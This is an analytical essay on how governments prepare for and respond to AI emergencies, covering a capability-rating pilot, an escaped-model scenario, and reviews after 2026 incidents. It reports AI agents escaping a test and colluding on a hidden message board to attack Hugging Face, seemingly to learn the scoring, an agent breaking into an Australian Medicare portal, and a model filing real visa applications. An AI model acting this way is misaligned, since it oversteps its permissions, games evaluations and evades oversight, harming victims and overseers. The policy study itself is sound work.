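Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do. A fire brigade, for example, keeps pumps, ladders and someone to answer the telephone without trying to predict which house will burn next. Planners imagine many different emergencies, list the response capabilities each would require, and give priority to those that help in many cases or prevent the worst outcomes. American defence planners and Dutch flood planners, among others, use versions of this approach.

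Capability assessment depends on judgement, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. The US Department of Homeland Security based a national list of capabilities on 15 scenarios from the mid-2000s. Twelve of them concerned terrorism, so the list was skewed towards the capabilities needed against it. The list also went out of date, because it was still based on the same scenarios after the threats had changed.

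Mengesha and colleagues, five researchers on an Arcadia Impact programme, applied the approach to AI in August 2026. They describe the work as a pilot.

#### Choosing scenarios and capabilities

The team chose four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To avoid near-duplicates, they varied the scenarios in each class along three axes with two values each, which gives eight combinations. For cyberattacks, the axes were whether someone intends the harm, whether access to the AI is concentrated or widespread, and whether the AI acts by itself or a human approves the decisive step. One combination is a deliberate attack by a single group using autonomous agents. Another is an accident with a widely available tool after its user approved the decisive step.

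For loss of control, the axes were instead whether the AI is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI systems have already begun improving themselves. Where several scenarios fitted a combination, the team usually chose the more severe one. Four classes of eight scenarios would make 32, but the paper gives the total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

Each capability pairs an action with a target. For instance, "contain" paired with "deployment" means cutting off an AI system already in use. The team listed 65 capabilities and had time to rate 13 of them.

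#### Rating them

The raters gave each capability up to five ratings in each scenario, and they rated most of the scenarios for severity.

| Rating | What it means | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable (A) | The scenario creates a need for the capability | 0 or 1 |
| Deployable (D) | A competent government could improvise it in time | 0 or 1 |
| Necessary (N) | The response fails without it, and nothing realistic could replace it | 0 or 1 |
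| Effectiveness (E) | From negligible to changing the course of the crisis | 1 to 3 |
| Externalities (X) | From money and effort only to severe harm, such as damage that lasts for years | 1 to 3 |
| Severity of the scenario (S) | National, global catastrophe, or a threat to humanity's existence | 1 to 3 |

The raters had to write down their reasons before giving a score. They also had to specify when the government would act, because shutting off a model in the first hour is a different measure from shutting it off in the third week.

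The team did not add the ratings into a total. A government chooses a decision rule and then counts the scenarios in which a capability passes it. Here ∧ means "and", and the vertical bars mean "the number of scenarios s for which this is true":

- *No-regret* = |{s : A ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ X ≤ 2}|, for capabilities that help without doing severe harm.
- *Decisive-only* = |{s : E = 3 ∧ X ≤ 2}|, for those that change the course of the crisis.
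- *Do-no-harm* = |{s : E ≥ 2 ∧ X = 1}|, for those that cost only money and effort.
- *Load-bearing* = |{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2}|, for those with no substitute.
- *Worst-case* = |{s : N ∧ E ≥ 2 ∧ S = 3}|, for those with no substitute in the most severe scenarios.

"No-regret" is a generous name, since the rule admits capabilities with significant negative effects on other people. The worst-case rule sets no limit on those effects. The paper gives a looser version, called "insurance", that also counts global catastrophes (S ≥ 2).

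#### A small example

A hypothetical matrix shows how much the choice of rule matters. In its first scenario, a very powerful unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. In the second, criminals use AI agents to disable hospital computers, and in the third, an amateur uses a public chatbot to make a dangerous pathogen.

| Capability | Escaped model (S = 3) | Hospital attack (S = 1) | Amateur pathogen (S = 2) |
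|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate departments and companies | A=1, N=0, E=2, X=1 | A=1, N=0, E=2, X=1 | A=1, N=0, E=2, X=1 |
| Cut off computing power | A=1, N=1, E=3, X=3 | A=1, N=0, E=2, X=2 | A=0 |
| Suspend a public AI model | A=1, N=0, E=1, X=2 | A=1, N=0, E=2, X=2 | A=1, N=1, E=3, X=2 |

Under the no-regret rule, coordination passes in all three scenarios. Suspending a model passes in two but fails against the escaped model, because the copies no longer run on the developer's machines. Cutting off computing power passes only in the hospital attack. It would work against the escaped model, but X = 3 because the shutdown would also disable many unrelated businesses.

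Under the worst-case rule, only the escaped-model scenario counts, because no other scenario has S = 3. Cutting off computing power is now the only capability that passes. Coordination, which previously ranked first, scores nothing because companies in this example could have organised a slower response by themselves.

A government that followed the first rule would fund coordination, while one that followed the second would seek the power to shut down data centres. But if engineers found a way to switch off only the affected machines, lowering X from 3 to 2, cutting off computing power would pass the no-regret rule in two scenarios, as many as suspending a model. The matrix thus shows which improvement would make a drastic measure acceptable.

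#### What the pilot found

In the real pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under nearly every rule. Mengesha and colleagues therefore suggest that a government could start on these before it settles how much risk to accept. That advice is sensible, and coordination takes few resources. But four of the five rules require E to be at least 2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Under decisive-only, the one rule with a higher threshold, mobilising institutions passed in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed AI system ranked highest with 32%.

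Loss-of-control scenarios required the most capabilities, in some cases up to 12 of the 13 rated at once, while biological scenarios required few. The gap between the capabilities a scenario required and those a competent government could put together in time was also largest for loss of control, at 62%, compared with 38% for biological weapons and 36% for cyberattacks. This is consistent with governments' published strategies, which rely on long-established public health and cybersecurity bodies that could do little about an escaped model.

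Mengesha and colleagues conclude that a government with only some of the 12 capabilities "may effectively hold nothing". This conclusion is too strong. They defined a capability as necessary if the response fails without it, so a response missing any of the 12 that raters marked as necessary fails by definition. A partial response might still slow an escaped model or protect hospitals from it.

The ratings are weak evidence. At most two raters, all from the research team, scored each capability. They could only make an informed guess at the effectiveness of measures that governments had never tried, and they had not coded the severity of the cyber scenarios. The team says the results are illustrative, and that its method measures which capabilities a crisis would require but does not assess which ones any particular government has. Completing the matrix would require several raters to score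 about 1,800 pairs of capability and scenario, with up to five ratings per pair. The researchers experimented with language models as raters but want to check them against human experts before relying on them.

### Following one scenario through

Officials can learn from a scenario without rating it. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. This example raises practical questions about who would notice, who would take charge and what they could legally do. Britain is a good country to ask these questions about because it publishes its arrangements.

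The developer would probably have the first evidence, in its own logs, though the July break-in at Hugging Face showed that a developer can miss such signs for days. A cloud company might see only a new customer who pays on time. Under the rules in force in late 2026, neither would have to tell the British government about the escape itself. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would not change this, because renting a computer is not a cyberattack, even when an AI model does it. The government might therefore first hear of the escape from a journalist or an allied intelligence agency.

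It is also unclear who would take charge. Under Britain's rules, the department with day-to-day responsibility for an issue leads in an emergency. AISI knows about models, the NCSC knows about intrusions, and the Cabinet Office coordinates crises that affect the whole country. Each could reasonably argue that it should lead, or that one of the others should. Mengesha and colleagues recommend naming a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, which would cost almost nothing.

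Whoever led the response would need the developer's logs and a description of the model, and would have to get the cloud company to switch off machines while preserving the evidence. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, concluded in a September 2025 study that the government lacked the powers to intervene. The study's author, Tommy Shaffer Shane, told TIME that officials might pull levers and find "they're not really attached to anything". Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, a law firm's summary, says CLTR proposed emergency powers to obtain information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to models.

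CLTR's claim needs some qualification, because the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary emergency regulations, which might cover orders to a company in Britain. But ministers would have to draft them during the crisis, and lawyers could argue over whether a model that had not yet harmed anyone counted as an emergency. The Cabinet Office has asked for views ahead of a review of the Act, which would be a good opportunity to settle that question.

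British law would help little if the machines were in Virginia or Singapore, and the government would depend on foreign officials and the cloud company's goodwill. Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, recommends that governments draft agreements and set up networks of technical experts and diplomatic back-channels before a crisis, so that they don't have to negotiate from scratch. According to Mengesha and colleagues, Chatham House's research found that officials built such networks during the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19, when they already needed them.

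All of this assumes that people could regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those in which it would be impossible. Emergency powers are useless against the second kind, and the only preparation is to make society harder for an AI system to attack. But officials may not know which kind they face, so they would be unwise to give up on a response just because it might fail.

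### Earlier studies of AI emergencies

The scenario above exposes gaps that researchers had described two years earlier. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) assessed how prepared the US government was for three hypothetical cases. In the first, a company uses AI to speed up its own research and then loses control of the system. In the second, an insider helps a foreign state steal a model's weights. In the third, a company releases the weights of a model with safeguards against biological misuse, and within months somebody finds a cheap way to bypass the safeguards.

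Wasil and colleagues examined whether the government would detect the threat in each case, pass the warning to the right people and respond in time. Their account of the second step is the most convincing. A junior official might receive a worrying report and not know whom to tell, or the report might reach a senior official who does not see why AI that speeds up AI research matters to national security. Both failures seem likely even if one finds the study's takeover scenario, which involves self-replicating weapons, far-fetched.

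The study's remedies included regular interviews with developers' staff, a hotline answered by trained people, government inspectors inside AI companies and an AI emergency office. Part of the study is out of date because it relied on reporting duties from President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. It also expected a developer's employees to notice danger first. OpenAI's staff apparently missed the Hugging Face break-in at first, so interviews and hotlines would not have warned the government any sooner, though inspectors with direct access to the logs might have.

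Wasil and colleagues covered three classes of threat and sketched several more, so it is unfair of Mengesha and colleagues to say that this study examines only one. Mengesha and colleagues say the same of CLTR's work and of an outline of a loss-of-control response plan that RAND, an American research organisation, published in October 2025. The real limitation of the study is that Wasil and colleagues picked their cases by hand, so nobody can tell which important ones they missed.

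CLTR based its 34 proposals on Shaffer Shane's political judgement that Britain would not get strict controls on AI models and would have to live with "more dangerous models more widely deployed" than it would like. The proposals therefore concentrate on emergencies, with duties to report serious incidents and regular exercises that include the leading AI companies. Their structure comes from Britain's biological security strategy. This approach is realistic for a country with few frontier developers, and it avoids a fight over rules for every model. It is less useful once a model's weights are public and nobody can recall the copies.

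Wasil and colleagues found the same limit in two of their three cases, and concluded that governments should focus mostly on prevention in those cases. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, also recommends better protection of model weights and a stronger safety culture at developers. Emergency powers are therefore a poor substitute for better security and safety practices at developers.

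### Tests inside government

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes possible futures to help officials plan, and says it is not a statement of policy. The five scenarios range from slower progress than expected to a take-off with major economic disruption, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). A department could use them to check whether a policy would work in all five. They are less useful to a duty officer, because they describe the state of the country rather than a sequence of events that somebody has to stop.

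Mengesha and colleagues compared their own crisis scenarios with these worlds and found that each crisis could happen in at least two of the five. They argue that ministers therefore cannot dismiss the crises as outside the government's own expectations. But the crises fit the take-off world best, and few could happen in the "Slow Burn" world, so someone who expects slow progress would reasonably want to spend less on preparing for them.

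The National Capabilities Assessment comes closer to a test of readiness. It is an internal review of how well the British government could respond to its reasonable worst-case scenarios. The 2026 assessment covered 23 response capabilities, and for the first time a dedicated team challenged the findings, with support from the Government Office for Science. The Cabinet Office says it is addressing "systemic findings" but does not say what they were, so outsiders cannot judge whether Britain did well.

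The value of Britain's National Capabilities Assessment for AI emergencies depends on the scenarios that go into it. A hospital that has lost its computers needs paper records and spare staff whether the attacker was a person or an AI agent, so an assessment of general emergencies covers a good deal of the harm AI could do. This supports the view that existing institutions can handle much of the problem. But an assessment whose worst cases omit loss of control would give assessors no reason to check whether anyone can find an escaped model or order a cloud company to cut it off. Mengesha and colleagues call the assessment Britain's only current route to preparing for acute AI emergencies, and note that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities those emergencies would require.

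*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated crisis called "Robot Insurgency" that RAND, a think tank, ran four times. Participants played the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, and had to recommend a response to an AI emergency. Repeating the simulation helps to separate problems with the government's arrangements from the habits of one group of players. But RAND designed it to explore how the United States should respond, not to measure how quickly actual agencies would.

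Governments have published much less about how their own officials perform. CISA rehearsed AI security incidents with companies in 2024 and used the lessons in a guide to sharing information, but the guide does not assess how well the participants did. Britain has shown that it can run a large exercise on another threat. Its pandemic exercise, Pegasus, took place over three main days and involved departments, local emergency planners and the devolved governments. The Cabinet Office plans to publish a report on it in winter 2026.

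A scenario can reliably show that a law is missing or that two departments each expect the other to lead, because officials can check those facts today. It cannot show how likely the emergency is. It also cannot show that a shutdown would work against a model that was trying to avoid one, because whoever writes the scenario decides how the model behaves. An exercise on the scale of Pegasus still couldn't show whether a shutdown would work, but it could measure how many hours pass before someone with legal authority calls the cloud company.

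## Real incidents and the official reviews that followed

In 2026 three governments dealt with real AI incidents, or something close to them. In April the US government learned that Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking. In June an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without being told to. In November attackers disrupted Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), apparently with the help of AI. Emails, official statements and press reports show roughly who noticed each problem, whom they told and who took charge.

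### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), traces the discovery of the Australian incident to July's break-in at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

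No government clearly took charge. OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities, and *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act covered the break-in but may not cover future incidents. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that the investigations were voluntary and limited, and that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. It also reports that California officials said the incident fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. California nevertheless sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI*, Los Angeles Times, 2026).

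After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI searched the records of what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". By 12 August it had documented the Australian intrusion, which had happened earlier, in June, but which OpenAI discovered later. The two incidents involved separate tasks.

Other developers also searched and soon found similar incidents that nobody had discovered or disclosed before, according to *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026). In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website between May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications and said the model had not compromised its systems.

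According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's new AI task force then said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put a senior Pentagon official in charge of designing a way to report them. Hoefer adds that three federal agencies later published voluntary practices for handling incidents. At the end of November, companies were still deciding how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

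### The agent in the Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model lacked the full safeguards of OpenAI's public products. It first tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme.

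The agent got around the access blocks there, retrieved public and non-public files, and wrote files to an internal server, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent reached medical records. The agent also accessed three other systems, according to a Guardian report cited in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

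In November the government tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament, at a senator's request. The dates below are in Australian Eastern Standard Time and come mainly from these documents, as set out in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion |
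| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox for security tip-offs from the public |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email during a daily check |
| 14 September | The team starts checking whether the flaw is real, and its head alerts other technology executives |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw, and the agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the national cyber defence agency |
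| 19 September | By now the Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute know |

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in California.

The Prime Minister's office learned of the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 of those days without telling the government. The government then took another nine days to inform the Prime Minister's office. OpenAI was therefore responsible for most of the reporting delay, but nine days would be a long time if an agent were still active in government systems.

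The delay inside the government occurred because Services Australia treated OpenAI's message as a report of a software flaw. OpenAI had reported a "security vulnerability" to a mailbox for vulnerabilities. Staff checked that the flaw was real, began to repair it and informed the technical agency, which is roughly what they should do with a flaw. But the email also said that an American company's AI model had made a government server carry out its instructions, and for several days nobody told the people responsible for AI policy or national security. By then, government staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready to.

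The national audit office, ANAO, had already found Services Australia's management of cyber incidents only partly effective. On 23 June, four days after the unnoticed intrusion, ASD co-signed an international warning about AI-powered attacks (Insurance Business, *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning*, 2026).

### The rapid review

PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, published on 24 September, asked whether Australia's laws, governance and information sharing were fit for a cyber incident involving AI. The department had to make recommendations in five areas:

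- what people should have to report about AI-driven cyber incidents, to whom, and above what threshold
- who does what within the federal government, and when officials must pass an incident upwards
- what AI firms owe the government in notification and cooperation
- whether existing offences, penalties and enforcement are enough to deter such incidents
- how to strengthen departments' own networks.

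PM&C led the review with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, ASD, the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. These bodies held most of the government's records, so they could gather the facts quickly. But agencies whose handling of the incident was in question also helped to judge it. Australian law provided another option, a Cyber Incident Review Board under the Cyber Security Act 2024 (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), but the terms of reference gave the board no role.

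The government published the 18 recommendations on 10 November 2026, less than seven weeks after the terms of reference, and accepted them all. It did not release the findings that day. The full report is now public but has no date in its opening pages.

PM&C found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but called the company's later cooperation constructive. Its main criticism of the government was about how it escalated the incident. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they did not consider its wider implications for policy and regulation early enough. The review also found that AI would change the likelihood and severity of many kinds of emergency, so agencies that lead on other hazards need to revisit their plans too. The review treated the intrusion as less important than what it revealed about the country's preparedness.

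The table groups the main recommendations by subject.

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Cooperation with AI firms | Exchange more information and staff with frontier developers, work with OpenAI's Australian taskforce, and encourage firms to do research and safety work in Australia |
| Reporting | Consider compulsory reporting, with deadlines, of incidents such as misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents; explore protections for people and companies that report incidents or near misses |
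| Criminal law | Consider penalties for the worst breaches of regulation, and an offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct |
| Escalation and information sharing | Improve the flow of information between technical agencies, other agencies involved and the National Cyber Security Coordinator, so that decision-makers hear sooner |
| Crisis arrangements | Have the agencies responsible for national crisis plans examine how AI affects their hazards, and report proposed changes by the end of 2026 |
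| The government's own defences | Train staff in AI, raise the minimum standard of security, replace old technology, take systems off the internet where possible and make more use of AI for defence |
| Expertise | Have the AI Safety Institute consider what capacity it needs to research and evaluate models |

("Misaligned" behaviour means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developer or user intended.)

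The government accepted 18 recommendations, but several of the most important ask it only to "consider" or "explore" something. EconoTimes points out that the recommendation on compulsory reporting contains no rule or start date. The recommendation on crisis plans is firmer because it has a deadline.

Albanese promised more than the review had asked for. He said the government would create an AI safety regulator able to impose significant penalties, and would introduce legislation in 2027. According to Bot Mutiny, ministers are considering six obligations for AI companies, including security controls at every stage of development, rapid notification of incidents and independent evaluation of models. A notification deadline might have eliminated most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew about the incident but said nothing. It would not have helped in the earlier weeks, when OpenAI apparently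 did not know what its agent had done, though security controls and monitoring during development might have.

Hacking laws are hard to apply when no person intended the hack, and the proposed offence addresses that difficulty. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said companies should not be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". But OpenAI discovered this incident by searching its own records, and then reported it. The offence could discourage such searches, because companies may fear prosecution for what they find.

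That makes the recommendation on legal protection as important as the one on criminal law. It is modelled on Australia's "Limited Use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information that an organisation gives them about a cyber incident. One section of the Cyber Security Act covers information volunteered by an "impacted entity", meaning the organisation that suffered the incident. In June that was Services Australia, but OpenAI had the evidence. With careful drafting, Parliament could follow both recommendations by extending similar protection to developers' reports while still punishing late reporting or careless testing.

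The first practical changes came before the review was finished. On 29 September the government told departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee and described new internal measures against rogue agents, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI will not face criminal penalties over the incident. When a reporter asked whether it would have broken the proposed laws, Albanese did not answer directly.

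### Mythos and the US government

The US government had a much better start with Mythos, because it knew about the danger before anyone had used the model to do serious damage. In April, before the release, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of major AI and technology companies about the security of their models. Bessent, who met bank chiefs on the day of the announcement, called the model's abilities a "step function change", meaning a sudden jump.

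The next stage was slower. Horizon reports that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, joined Bessent in meetings with Anthropic and reportedly favoured a voluntary framework. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, who was still influential, reportedly intervened to delay an earlier version of the executive order. President Trump signed the order in June, about two months after the meeting with the banks, and gave agencies weeks more to carry it out. Export controls on Anthropic's models followed within weeks, though the order had not mentioned them.

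Two months is quick for a new federal policy but slow compared with the pace of AI. The choice of the Treasury to lead is more worrying. It was new to AI policy, but it is responsible for the security of the financial sector, and its secretary was energetic. Banks are used to being summoned by the Treasury. Hospitals and water companies are equally exposed to a model that finds software flaws, but they are so much more scattered that nobody could gather most of them in one room.

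Two bodies that might have been expected to lead the response did not. The National Security Council normally coordinates security policy across the government, but its cyber staff were reportedly not central to drafting the order, which gave the council no task. The order also gave CAISI only a marginal role, even though it already had agreements with developers. Existing institutions were able to respond, but the response depended heavily on which officials were interested and influential that spring. Horizon describes power in the White House as somewhat informal and quick to shift.

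### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

The Department for Work and Pensions pays Britain's state pension and most of its working-age benefits. On Thursday 26 November an attack hit its systems, and the department took its online welfare and pensions services down as a precaution, but payments continued. On 1 December the services were still offline, and the government had not said when they would return. The department had found no evidence that the attackers took customers' data, though some of the affected systems held personal information.

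On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated an AI-enabled attack, but later in the same answer he said the government was "confirming" it. His office said that day only that the evidence "suggested" AI. According to Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, the government had not named a suspect, said which agency had made the assessment, or said whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself.

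Speed alone is weak evidence that AI was involved, because hackers used automated tools long before they had AI agents. The government may have better evidence that it cannot publish during an investigation. Until it publishes such evidence, the attack is a useful test of how Britain responds to a serious cyber incident but provides little evidence of what AI can do.

According to the Prime Minister's Office, Burnham announced three inquiries at once: an urgent investigation into the cause, an expert-led review by the DWP of lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid review of every department's cyber defences, to be commissioned by the Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant. He also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI and an amendment to the cyber security bill.

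An expert-led review could be valuable, especially if it explains why a precaution kept services offline for days. The purpose of the other two inquiries is less clear. Martin could not establish how the first, an investigation, differed from what normally follows a cyberattack on the government. The second concerns the state of departments' defences, but ministers already knew in January that they could not meet their target of protecting all government organisations from known vulnerabilities by 2030. Another review can update and better prioritise the list of weak systems, but departments still have to replace them.

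While its websites were down, the department kept making the payments that millions of people depend on. This is the most encouraging part of the episode. If the department had planned for such an outage, the plan was useful regardless of whether a person or an AI carried out the attack.

### Are these attacks new?

The NCSC's November assessment, which came shortly before the attack on the DWP, found that AI-assisted attacks exploited only familiar weaknesses. If standard good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, governments mainly need to get better at applying it.

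The Australian case supports the NCSC's position more than one might expect. The agent got into the portal through a flaw in a public website. Finding and repairing that flaw required no special understanding of AI, and PM&C's advice on defence is mostly conventional. According to iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI*, other Australian guidance also tells agencies to get the fundamentals right before they buy AI defences, because badly implemented AI can add risks of its own.

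But the basics have to change when attacks get faster. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* (2026) warns that attackers may use AI to work out within hours how to exploit a flaw, to attack many victims at once and to combine several minor flaws into a serious breach. It therefore tells boards to accept brief outages and the occasional faulty patch in return for faster patching, and to make a named executive accountable for AI-related risks. A department that installs patches once a month might have counted as well run a few years ago, but it would be exposed for weeks to an attacker who needs only hours.

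The British government has admitted that it cannot fix all its known weaknesses by 2030, and the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure before then. Even if good practice would stop nearly all of these attacks, a government could still face years of successful ones before that practice is in place. It will need people who can detect them, shut systems down safely and keep paying pensions.

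Autonomy raises a different problem, which victims cannot solve by securing their own systems. A better-maintained Medicare portal would have kept the agent out, but OpenAI would still have been running an agent that broke into other people's websites, and it might have broken into another. The evidence was in OpenAI's records. Someone at the developer has to notice such an agent before it can be stopped, and governments can learn from the incident only if they hear about it. Eight days before the DWP attack, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had listed mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop among the gaps in Britain's arrangements.

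Reporting by developers has limits too. Matias and Zhang describe a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available AI models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to another. The worm adapted its strategy as it spread. If criminals did the same, no developer would have logs to hand over or be able to shut the model off. Governments would have to fall back on protecting computers and limiting the damage, which is the NCSC's field.

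The NCSC is therefore right about how attackers get in, and a government with limited money should spend most of its cyber budget on blocking those routes. But the NCSC's argument does not show that existing arrangements are enough for an incident that begins inside an AI company. Handling such an incident requires a duty to report it and someone in government who understands what the report means. Both cost little compared with replacing old computers, so funding them would take little money from that work.

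### What a review of one incident can and cannot do

Unlike routine planning, a review straight after an incident has fresh evidence and ministers who want answers. PM&C took less than seven weeks to produce recommendations on subjects from criminal law to staff secondments, and the government accepted them on the day it published them. Real events also include details that a scenario writer would probably leave out. In this case, the first warning of a rogue AI agent arrived before dawn in a mailbox for the public and sat there until staff made their daily check the next afternoon.

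The same closeness to events narrows what a review examines. All of PM&C's terms of reference concern cyber incidents or the security of government systems. The review noted that AI affects other hazards, but left that question to the agencies that lead on them. It had no comparable reason to examine the theft of a model or its use to make a biological weapon. The American response to Mythos was similarly narrow. Horizon notes that the lead agencies have that role because AI transformed hacking first. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, expects biology to have its own "Mythos moment" soon. Many experts doubt it, but if Ball is right, most of the officials who learned from the spring of 2026 will be in departments that don't lead on biological threats.

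Which incidents get reviewed also depends on chance. Governments that wait for a known incident before reviewing their arrangements rely on somebody else to find it. Australia examined its arrangements because OpenAI found the June intrusion in old records. OpenAI had searched those records because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and that break-in was too visible to miss. If OpenAI had kept poorer records, the June intrusion might never have been reviewed. GovAI notes that the public learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI firms, their victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

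The harm was also small. Albanese called the privacy impact "minor", and officials had time to check a flaw, hold meetings and draft a public statement. The Australian incident shows almost nothing about whether anyone could order OpenAI or a cloud company to stop an agent that was still spreading, because the activity had ended by the time the government knew about it.

Finally, PM&C's review was a one-off. Its terms of reference did not provide for anyone to return a year later and check whether departments had shared information faster or taken old systems offline. Ministers say work on the recommendations has begun, and the agencies responsible for crisis plans have a deadline at the end of 2026. After that, any check on the results depends on auditors, Parliament and continued interest from ministers.

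## What auditors and parliamentary inquiries have found

Auditors check whether a government has kept its published commitments, such as those in a strategy, or met its legal duties. They ask departments for evidence and report any shortfall. Auditors and parliamentary committees do not answer to ministers, unlike the officials who wrote Australia's rapid review, and they can investigate without waiting for an incident.

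In Britain, the National Audit Office (NAO) examines public spending on behalf of Parliament and publishes its findings. The Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs, then questions the civil servants responsible and makes recommendations. The government replies to each one, saying whether it agrees and by what date it will act. It also reports its progress on earlier recommendations. HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes Progress Report* (2025) covers recommendations going back to the parliamentary session that began in 2017. This system comes close to the duty to respond that a standing policy process would need, but it applies only to subjects that the auditors and MPs choose.

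### The state of government computers

In 2022 the government promised to be "significantly hardened" to cyberattack by 2025, and to make the whole public sector resilient to known kinds of attack by 2030. The National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (January 2025) concluded that the government had not improved quickly enough to meet the 2025 target and had no plan for how organisations would meet the 2030 one.

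Until April 2023 the government had no reliable data on its own security. Departments graded themselves, and from those grades the Cabinet Office estimated that a quarter of government organisations met the minimum standard. It then introduced GovAssure. Each department agrees which security outcomes it needs, given how likely it is to be a target, and assesses its most important systems against them. Independent reviewers check the assessment.

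In the first year, 35 departments assessed 72 critical systems, and reviewers checked 58 of them. Departments were weak at keeping track of their equipment, watching their networks for intruders and planning a response. Officials told ministers that the risk was "extremely high". These are old failings, but an AI agent that searches exhaustively is well suited to finding a server that a department has lost track of.

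Departments also reported at least 228 "legacy" systems (outdated technology still in use) in March 2024. They rated 63 of these red because their problems were both likely and serious, and they had no fully funded plan to fix 120 of the systems. GovAssure, the government's best security test, left out legacy systems because many of its controls would not suit them, even though some are among the systems most likely to be vulnerable.

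The NAO's *Cyber threat to UK government is severe and advancing quickly* calls the skills shortage the biggest risk to building resilience. In 2023–24, one in three cyber security posts in central government was vacant or held by a temporary worker. In several departments more than half the posts were vacant, and 70% of the specialists who design secure systems were temporary.

These findings complicate the argument that governments should leave AI threats to existing institutions and routine repairs. Departments had a strategy, a deadline and £1.3 billion for cyber security and old technology, but from 2023 some cut back their security programmes to pay for other priorities. The repairs may well be the right use of the money, as the NCSC argues, but a department under financial pressure can put them off for years without anyone outside noticing.

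The National Audit Office also describes the harm an attack can do without AI. In June 2024 hackers attacked a company that analyses blood and tissue samples for hospitals in south-east London, and two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 procedures. The audit did not cover businesses like this one, local councils, or systems that hold secret material, so its figures describe only part of the country's exposure.

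### What the government did about it

The Public Accounts Committee took evidence in March 2025 and reported in May. It found a "substantial gap" between the threat and the government's ability to respond, according to the technology news site DIGIT. SC Magazine UK reports that the count of legacy systems had risen to 319 by then. Some of the increase probably came from better counting, since departments had only recently started to keep proper lists.

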